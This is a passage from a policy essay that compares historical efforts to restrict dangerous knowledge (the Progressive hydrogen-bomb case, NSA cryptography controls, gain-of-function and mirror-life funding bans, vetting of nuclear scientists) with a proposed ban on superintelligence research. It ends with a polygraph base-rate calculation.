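### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

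The hardest test of born secrecy came in 1979, when a magazine tried to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no access to classified documents. He had used unclassified sources to piece together the basic idea of the Teller–Ulam design, in which a fission bomb sets off a much larger fusion explosion. Morland, who described himself in a later talk as a nuclear weapons abolitionist (Morland, 2005), wanted to show readers that secrecy gave them a false sense of security.

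On February 27 the magazine, *The Progressive* of Madison, Wisconsin, sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8. According to the court's opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9. On March 26 he offered both sides mediation, at the suggestion of the Federation of American Scientists, and issued a preliminary injunction when they did not agree to it.

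Morland and his editors argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government replied that some of the material was new, and that even public facts can become dangerous when someone puts them together. Its witnesses included the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the wartime bomb and swore that parts of the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons.

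Warren sided with the government. He thought the article could save a medium-sized country time in developing a hydrogen bomb by helping it avoid "blind alleys". He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb requires a large industry and a group of skilled scientists. He also reasoned that a later court could correct the violation of the magazine's rights if he wrongly silenced it, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone.

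Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reason in much the same way, and their argument has the same weakness. If the feared disaster is bad enough, even a very small chance of causing it seems to justify censorship, so the ruling depends heavily on how carefully the judge examines that chance. Warren had sworn statements from famous physicists on both sides and admitted that wise and patriotic people disagreed completely.

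The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the bomb as a hobby, wrote Senator Charles Percy a letter with a diagram and a list of the bomb's key components. Copies reached several newspapers. The government got a court order against one of them, the *Daily Californian*, but in September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter. The next day the Justice Department moved to drop both cases, saying that publication had made them moot, though it did not rule out criminal charges. *The Progressive* then ran Morland's article.

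The lawsuit may have done more damage than the article would have. Before it, readers could not know whether Morland, a freelance writer, had guessed correctly. Bethe's sworn statement confirmed that much of his guess was right. Physics Today asks whether the government itself leaked the secret by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

AI researchers could learn from a censor in the same way. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best training methods can look unremarkable in small experiments, researchers without large clusters would find out which ones were worth pursuing by seeing which ones officials suppressed.

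Warren expected the Supreme Court to settle whether the Constitution allows this kind of censorship, but the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* lists the case among the few American decisions that stopped the publication of a story, but the decision was one trial judge's preliminary ruling. Nobody knows whether Congress can make a private citizen's own idea secret from the moment they think of it. A law against publishing AI methods would raise the same question, and it could also be challenged under later rulings that treat computer code as speech.

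### Three physicists design a bomb

In May 1964 a government laboratory, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began testing how effective the secrecy around bomb designs was. It asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had recent doctorates and no experience with weapons.

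The rules appear in the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), which the government has released with most of the technical content blacked out. The physicists could read anything public. They could also ask for unclassified calculations and simulated test results, but only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. They were also told to assume that any material could be made into any shape, so they didn't have to solve problems of manufacturing or procurement.

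The law on Restricted Data applied to the physicists from the first day. They needed top-level clearances to hold their own ideas, and they kept their work in 35 classified notebooks.

They worked mostly part time and finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years. They chose a plutonium design partly because it was a more interesting problem, though they could have finished much sooner with a simpler uranium weapon like the one dropped on Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the project's editor, James Frank, told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Dobson remembered that its estimated power was on the order of the Hiroshima bomb's.

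There is some reason to be cautious about that verdict. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design found that some of the team's numbers didn't match the laboratory's own calculations. In a surviving passage of their critique, they wrote that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Because the report is censored, it is unclear how serious the disagreement was. Frank also doubted that any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory chose its recruits carefully and these men ranked in the top quarter of new American PhDs.

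Other conditions made the task harder than it would be for a real government. The team could not discuss its ideas with colleagues, and misunderstandings in the written exchanges slowed it down. A real weapons program would also learn from building and testing parts. On balance, the experiment shows that by the mid-1960s a small, able group could work out most of the design of a basic fission bomb on paper.

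The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment knew that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not, and they could draw on twenty years of open literature about explosives, shock waves and reactors. Their success therefore does not show that secrecy was useless in 1945. They also did not think they could design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test.

### How much secrecy slowed other countries

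The best case for secrecy is the hydrogen bomb. Warren observed that only five countries had one in 1979, about 26 years after the first American explosion, even though Morland claimed that the secret was easy to find. Warren also described how French physicists in the late 1930s overlooked a basic feature of the chain reaction, a mistake nobody caught for about a year. Hiding a simple idea can therefore delay a rival considerably.

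The fact that only five countries have built hydrogen bombs is weak evidence by itself that secrecy worked, since most countries had no fission bomb to start from and many did not want one. A better comparison is between countries that already had fission bombs. France took more than eight years to get from its first fission test in 1960 to its first hydrogen bomb, and a lack of plutonium did not hold it back for most of that time. China faced the same American secrecy and took less than three years. Secrecy probably delayed France by several years, but it did not reliably delay determined governments.

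The need for practical skill also slowed proliferation. Frank told officials that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that passing on real understanding was much harder. Historians use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that people learn from practice and colleagues and can't get from documents.

Fissile material was the larger barrier to a first bomb. Frank's report put the cost of a plutonium plant at about $60 million in 1960s dollars, plus $10 million a year to run it. The plant would employ several hundred people, and a separate weapons complex would need about 400 more. By comparison, the design had taken three person-years. The National Security Archive still considers getting fissile material the biggest obstacle for a country that wants the bomb, though it also thinks design information should be protected.

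AI chips are the counterpart of plutonium in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. As long as frontier AI work takes thousands of chips, a leaked training method does limited harm, much as a bomb design does in a country without plutonium. Once better methods make that work possible on a small hidden cluster, controlling chips no longer prevents it, and the ban depends on secrecy alone.

Secrecy would also be a weaker barrier to building superintelligence than it was to building the bomb. The Nth Country physicists had to assume that they could make any part they designed. For software that assumption is nearly true, because someone who has the code and enough chips can run it the same day. A ban would also start late. Nuclear secrecy began within two years of the discovery of fission, but AI researchers have published their methods openly for decades, and a new law could hide only what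 they find next.

Secrecy might still be useful if it delayed a covert project by a few years, as it seems to have delayed France. But supporters of a ban want a delay of decades, and secrecy can fail quickly, as it did when the government dropped its case a day after a newspaper published Hansen's letter.

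## The attempt to control cryptography research

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a closer match than nuclear weapons for AI research that needs few chips, because it takes only mathematics, software and ordinary computers, while a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. From 1977 to 2000 the US government tried to control civilian work on cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, led the effort. The effort failed to stop the research but kept strong encryption out of many commercial products.

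### A secret idea found twice

People once had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and governments sent couriers to deliver the keys. Public-key cryptography removes that step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key that unlocks it.

British government mathematicians discovered public-key cryptography first. James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had the general idea in 1969 but could not make it work. Clifford Cocks, a young recruit, found a practical method in November 1973, according to *Non-secret encryption*. Schneier recounts in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ began releasing the papers only in December 1997.

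Meanwhile, university researchers had worked out the same ideas independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in November 1976, and a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA. GCHQ was therefore ahead by about seven years on the general idea, less than four on Cocks's method, and about two on Williamson's. Diffie accepts that GCHQ made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

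These are three linked ideas from one field, and intelligence agencies may hold others that nobody outside has found. But few outsiders were working on cryptography. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted only a few dozen researchers in the field, even after public-key methods had made it popular. If a ban cut AI research to Scher's guess of 1 to 10 percent of current effort, the equivalent of hundreds of experts could still be working on it.

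### Threats, a secrecy order and a failed bill

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing research on encryption might break weapons export rules, which covered cryptographic equipment. The letter gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted alone. According to the NSA's declassified internal history, he had already been promoting the idea inside the agency.

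Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting graduate students present their own work, because the university would find it harder to defend them. In October Hellman gave the talks while two students stood on the stage, according to a *Stanford Magazine* article by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). The government took no action. *Scientific American* had already described RSA in August, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the full report.

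Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from, but its staff would not say. Officials enforcing a ban on AI methods would also have to choose whether to name the forbidden topics, since violators could use a precise list to decide where to look.

The next clash came in April 1978, when the NSA had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The penalty for disclosing the device was up to two years in prison. The university did not use the formal appeal process, but the order was lifted by June. Administrators apparently achieved this through their own contacts, according to the 1978 *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*. Protests against the order had also drawn wide press coverage.

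Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), refused to excuse it as "a well-meaning mid-level blunder". The committee also found no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were "born classified", as nuclear weapons data are.

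Inman wanted a law to settle the matter. The NSA's draft bill would have created a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, and violators could have gone to prison for five years. According to the NSA's history, the bill was "basically dead on arrival", since both Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen military control over technology.

The agency also reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work. It read Rivest's application before he developed RSA and returned it without comment, because the wording was too general for the reviewers to notice the threat. Intelligence agencies already knew the technique and considered it secret. If reviewers with that advantage could miss RSA, reviewers of AI proposals would probably miss ideas that nobody has had yet.

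### Voluntary review before publication

After the bill failed, Inman turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

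Instead, the group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would suggest changes and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could still ignore the result. Hellman voted for the plan. Only Davida dissented, arguing that voluntary review could be a first step toward compulsory review.

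By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction but does not describe the changes. According to the NSA's history, there were very few requests, and most were easy to meet. In one case the agency helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir.

The NSA may have raised few objections because the research was mostly harmless, or because it asked only for what authors would accept. Either way, the system did not test whether researchers would withhold an important discovery. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper could be published despite the review process, especially since journals were considering papers while the agency reviewed them.

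Reviewing cryptography papers was also easier than reviewing AI papers would be. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year, most of them knew one another, and the NSA understood the subject at least as well as they did. The review system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied.

### Weaker products

The government had more success controlling encryption products than research papers. In the 1970s the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key in the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which was used for unclassified government data and later by banks. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. IBM had planned 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56, which made searching every key 256 times easier than it would have been with 64. By 1993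 an engineer had designed a $1 million machine that could find a 56-bit key in an average of three and a half hours.

Export controls also weakened the products sold to Americans. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002) that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a stronger version for the home market was expensive and showed foreign customers that they were getting something worse, so companies tended to sell weak encryption everywhere. In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if the keys had no more than 40 bits, which a personal computer of the time could crack in about a month.

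Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty years. Low demand also caused some of that delay. Inman recalled that strong systems became available but almost nobody outside governments wanted them. The effect of the controls is therefore clearest in the 1990s, when companies wanted to sell strong encryption but still shipped weak versions.

That kind of success would be much less useful in enforcing a ban on superintelligence. The NSA gained whenever most people used weak encryption, even if a few used something better, but a ban fails if even one group builds superintelligence.

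### One programmer and one student

In 1991 a Senate bill included a nonbinding resolution that equipment makers should let the government read encrypted messages. In response, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away, and it soon spread around the world. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years over the export of PGP, an offense that could bring 51 months in prison, according to Arthur in *The Independent*. Zimmermann maintained that someone else had put the program on the internet, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports.

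In his Senate testimony, Zimmermann (1996) said he had written the encryption program PGP from published research and released it before encryption "became illegal". The threat of a law had made him release it sooner. AI researchers who opposed a ban might also release methods and models in the months between its announcement and the date it took effect.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court. He had noticed that they covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short output that is hard to reverse. His program, Snuffle, showed how to build an encryption system around any such function, and the code filled less than four printed pages. Article VIII of the draft AI treaty may be open to the same trick, since someone could present a general training method as one for medical scans.

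The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a license to publish the code, a paper about it, or instructions in English. After he sued, the department exempted the paper. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges ruled for him. They held that source code is protected expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas precisely. They also found that officials had almost unlimited discretion over licenses and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that courts could not review their decisions.

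The appeals court withdrew this opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened the export rules and got the case declared moot, so the ruling set no binding precedent. As in the *Progressive* case, the government's retreat kept the issue from reaching the Supreme Court.

A ban on publishing AI methods could avoid some of the judges' objections by using narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick court review. The government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, an argument that might have justified censorship. It would surely make that argument about superintelligence, but it would struggle to show that one paper describing a 10 percent saving in compute posed an immediate danger.

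### The government gives way

By 1996 the export controls were losing support. A National Research Council panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. That December President Clinton moved licensing for civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but the rules stayed strict.

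In 1998 the administration also persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. The administration hoped other members would restrict anything stronger. Then evidence emerged that Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, might be spying on European companies. According to Diffie and Landau, European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed it for protection against the United States.

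In September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would loosen the export rules itself, as a bill to loosen them headed for a vote in the House. From January 2000, companies could export retail products with keys of any length, though some sales to foreign governments still needed approval. The European Union dropped its internal controls that June, and in July the United States ended licensing for exports to EU members and several other countries.

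### Why the controls failed

Commercial demand explains the retreat of 1999 well, but not the earlier failure to control research, because by Inman's account only governments and drug dealers were buying encryption in the late 1970s. A ban on superintelligence would face commercial pressure even if major powers supported it. Companies would expect to make far more money from advanced AI than they did from encryption, and they would lobby for looser rules.

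Free-speech law also made the controls harder to defend. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers warned that restricting the export of cryptographic ideas raised unresolved First Amendment questions. But the NSA's bill failed for political reasons, and no final court ruling forced the government to loosen the rules. An American ban on AI research would face the same constitutional objections even if a treaty required it, while a Chinese ban would not.

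The lack of agreement that cryptography research risked catastrophe probably did more to defeat the controls on it. When Inman visited Berkeley, the faculty were hostile until one administrator asked them to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger. They then began discussing compromises. Secret evidence would not have persuaded everyone, since the 1996 panel had access to it and still favored wider use of encryption. Encryption protects banks and companies as well as criminals, so reasonable people could accept the NSA's warnings and still want encryption to spread. If major powers agreed that superintelligence might kill everyone, they would have much less reason to accept the danger for the sake of the benefits.

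Other countries had little reason to help the United States control encryption, because its export controls helped American intelligence agencies read their messages. By March 1994 a study had counted 1,952 encryption products in 33 countries. A ban on superintelligence that protected every member country from the same danger would give governments a better reason to enforce it, and a researcher could not escape it simply by moving to another member country.

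But even if governments agree, some individuals may not. Zimmermann needed only published papers and a personal computer, and he acted because he distrusted the government. Open-source programmers, who share their code freely, later made export controls even harder to enforce, because there was often no single manufacturer to regulate. If AI research comes to need as little equipment as PGP did, major powers that signed a treaty would still have to stop people like Zimmermann and the open-source programmers.

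## Pauses on dangerous virus research

Biologists have several times restricted their own research, whereas the NSA tried to restrict cryptography from outside, against the wishes of most people in the field. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere complied.

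The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the institutions it supports. NIH loosened the guidelines within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. The guidelines are still in force, though NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy on all biohazards.

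Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause but a weak one for a ban that lasts decades. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, no industry depended on them yet, and the scientists who stopped expected to start again soon.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu more contagious in ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The researchers wanted to learn whether it could evolve to spread through the air, so that health agencies could watch for warning signs.

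The public argument began only after the experiments were over. By then Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the authors and journals to publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not order them to. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them.

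Nobody set up such a system. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu experts, favored publishing both papers in full. The following month the advisory board read revised versions, which made clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

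The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export law. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology, which needed a license under European rules against the spread of weapons. The US State Department had made a similar demand of Daniel Bernstein over his encryption code. Fouchier objected but applied, and the government granted the license in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the license requirement in court. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the exemption for basic scientific research did not cover the paper, because the project had a practical aim. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without settling whether scientists need a license to publish.

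In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible. They extended the halt, which ended in January 2013. The US government published new rules for such research the next month, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The halt gave officials time to write rules, but it could not undo the two discoveries.

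### From a funding pause to a funding ban

After several accidents at its own laboratories in 2014, the US government stopped new funding that October for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered only experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). The government required researchers under contract to stop, but only asked those with existing grants to pause.

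NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. Its director later put the number at 21 and said that 10 of them received exemptions over the following years, which allowed them to continue, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

Officials had planned a 12-month review, but the pause lasted more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) records that it ended on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a special review for proposals that might create more dangerous pandemic germs. According to an undated HHS page, only three projects had gone through this review, and the pause had already affected two of them.

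In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a broader policy, which institutions had a year to prepare for. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus in an article by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but on May 5 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

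Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. More than fourteen months later, on July 20, 2026, the government issued that policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which prohibits federal funding for such research. If a project only might produce a forbidden result, a national review board must first advise that it falls outside the ban.

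The new system was still not fully working in mid-November 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all research that NIH has flagged stays on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either November 17 or mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to November 16, still includes the policy among future changes. By then the suspension that Trump ordered had lasted about eighteen months.

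### What funders and journals can control

American controls on this research work mainly through money. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids developing germs as weapons, but it does not stop a scientist from making a virus more contagious in order to study it. A funder can refuse to pay for such work, and the 2026 policy also requires scientists to state in writing whether their proposal falls within the forbidden or doubtful categories. The review board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years.

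The 24-hour rule deals with accidental discoveries, like the medical company stumbling on a better way to train general AI. The biologist has a strong reason to report, since hiding the result could end a career that depends on grants. An AI company funded by investors and sales would have only the threat of punishment as a reason to report.

Funding rules can also reach some private work. A university that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field, including projects that donors or companies pay for, and report the risky ones every year. The government only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later. Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding and to draft any law they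 needed. The 2026 policy, issued well after that deadline, says that stopping all such research would take a new law and leaves the next steps to a working group.

The US government can do little about research abroad except withdraw its funding. The new policy forbids funding for any life-science research in "countries of concern", a category that includes China, and requires checks on safety oversight elsewhere. Laboratories that lose American funding can continue with money from other sources. American officials may then know less about the work, because foreign partners no longer have to send them progress reports.

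Journals have less control than funders because they see a paper after the dangerous work is finished and can only decide whether to print it. When the funding pause ended in 2017, experts said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that nobody had settled how to report such findings responsibly. The 2026 policy only suggests that editors consider stricter review. Editors would have even less control over AI research, because researchers often post their work online themselves.

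The policy also exempts purely computational work, such as designing a new virus on a computer, unless it involves one of the listed foreign countries, institutions or people. A project comes under the rules once it includes plans to make the organism. Governments can therefore intervene at a physical step, which has no equivalent in AI research. They could separately limit the biological data used to train AI models.

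### What counts as gain of function

Most experiments that count as gain-of-function research in the ordinary scientific sense are harmless, so officials have had to define a dangerous subset. Critics have called their definition both too narrow and too broad.

The 2014 definition was narrow and fairly clear, but it depended on what officials expected an experiment to do. NIH decided that coronavirus experiments linked to a laboratory in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause. According to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, some of the hybrid viruses in those experiments later proved more infectious and more harmful in genetically altered mice. The group is critical of the research, and it accepts that nobody has proved where the COVID-19 virus came from. The case still shows how a rule that relies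 on predictions can let through work it was meant to stop.

The 2025 order covered any infectious agent or toxin instead of only the three viruses, and it listed seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier spread, and resistance to useful drugs. An experiment must also be able to cause "significant societal consequences". When NIH applied this definition, it suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 of them were for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. An NIH official flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

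NIH suspended twelve of the tuberculosis awards under the clause on drug resistance. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. NIH staff had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe before the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, put them back on the list. In OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH says the staff had been asked to list every project that might qualify and should not have narrowed the list.

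Both accounts can be true. Officials may be blamed for a pandemic if they approve a dangerous project, but they will probably face only complaints from scientists if they stop a useful one. People enforcing a ban on AI research would have the same reason to restrict too much of it, and they would fear a worse disaster.

The 2026 policy tries to limit guesswork by counting an outcome as possible only if experts would generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". That still leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy's broad categories could stop research the country needs to fight outbreaks.

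The AI treaty could also use either a narrow rule or a broad one. A rule modeled on the 2014 pause might forbid any method that halves the compute a language model needs to reach a given test score. Researchers could understand that rule, but it would not cover entirely new kinds of AI. The treaty's actual phrase, research that would "materially advance toward ASI", does cover them, but someone has to judge what qualifies, much as with "significant societal consequences".

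Measuring the result is easier in AI in one respect. Testing whether a virus has become more contagious requires making the dangerous virus, but an inspector can test a training method on a small, harmless model. However, the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a small test may miss the best methods.

A bigger difference is that most virologists who strengthen a germ want to understand or treat a disease, while AI engineers usually want a more capable system, because that is what they sell. Virologists can often look for a safer experiment that answers the same question. A definition that covers research "seeking" greater capability would therefore include much of ordinary AI research, whereas the biological definition includes a small part of biology.

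### The call not to build mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade.

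Some signers were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had been working toward a mirror cell. Scientists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. About nineteen months after the journal article, the 2026 American policy barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

This is the closest biological parallel to a ban on superintelligence, because it aims to prevent something that does not exist yet and has no planned end date. It has been much easier to agree on, because few laboratories were working toward mirror cells and no company was earning money from them. Most of the expected benefits come from mirror molecules, which might make longer-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce these without a living cell. No one has had to enforce the restriction against a laboratory that was close to succeeding.

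Scientists still disagree about how early to stop. Some of the dispute is over building a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It would help chemists make drugs, but it would also remove a major obstacle to building a mirror cell. The American rule covers only whole organisms, so researchers can still work on the parts. A similar rule for AI would be of little use, because the parts are better training methods, which anyone with enough chips can combine quickly.

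## How states have controlled nuclear weapons scientists

Governments have restricted the freedom of nuclear weapons scientists because these scientists can take dangerous skills to another country. American rules on dangerous biology leave individuals much freer. They apply mainly to projects, so a virologist who loses a grant can still move abroad, take another job and talk to anyone. Personnel controls on weapons scientists have included clearances, travel limits, monitoring, interviews and paid alternative work. The United States vetted its weapons scientists, and the Soviet Union confined its own. After the Soviet collapse, foreign governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work at home. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors questioned scientists to find out what they knew.

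### Clearances in the United States

A weapons designer needs a Q clearance from the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories. Federal investigators check a person's finances, police record, drug use and foreign ties before that person may see Restricted Data. The checks continue after hiring. Under the Human Reliability Program, a supervisor, medical staff and security officials also conduct yearly reviews of people who handle weapons or bomb-grade material. These workers take random drug and alcohol tests, and a manager can immediately remove them from the work for problems such as heavy drinking, without having to prove disloyalty.

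Cleared staff must report foreign trips in advance and tell security officers about close contacts with foreigners. No American, with or without a clearance, may help a foreign country produce plutonium or enriched uranium, even by giving advice, unless the Department of Energy has authorized it. In 2017 a federal court sentenced Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer, to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state nuclear company without that authorization.

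The best-known failure came before most of these rules existed. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. British security officers had a report of his politics but cleared him for secret work on the bomb because the project needed him. When he joined the British mission to the Manhattan Project, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance. In 1944 he reached Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and worked on the core of the plutonium weapon. He gave Soviet intelligence "a rather detailed diagram and description" of it, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

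Vetting never caught Klaus Fuchs. In 1949, American codebreakers found evidence of his spying in wartime Soviet messages, and he confessed the following January. By then he had also helped Britain develop its own bomb. His British colleagues had left their written records at Los Alamos, as the rules required, but Fuchs had secretly taken papers with him and remembered the work unusually well. He spied out of conviction, so higher pay would not have stopped him.

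### What polygraphs can catch

A polygraph test records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. In 1999 Congress made the tests compulsory for many people with access to nuclear secrets, raising the number who had to take them to 13,000, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

A committee of scientists then reviewed the evidence in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test more accurate than the research supports. The examiners can set the test to catch most of the spies or to spare most of the innocent, with these results:

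| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Spies among all who fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Spare the innocent | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

The test does badly because spies are so rare. If p is the share of spies in the workforce, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of innocent people who fail, then the share of spies among all who fail is

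sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If one in 1,000 people who take a test is a spy, and 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people fail it, then about 0.5% of those who fail are spies, or one spy for every 200 innocent people. For spies to make up half of those who fail, the share of innocent people who fail would have to be about 200 times lower.

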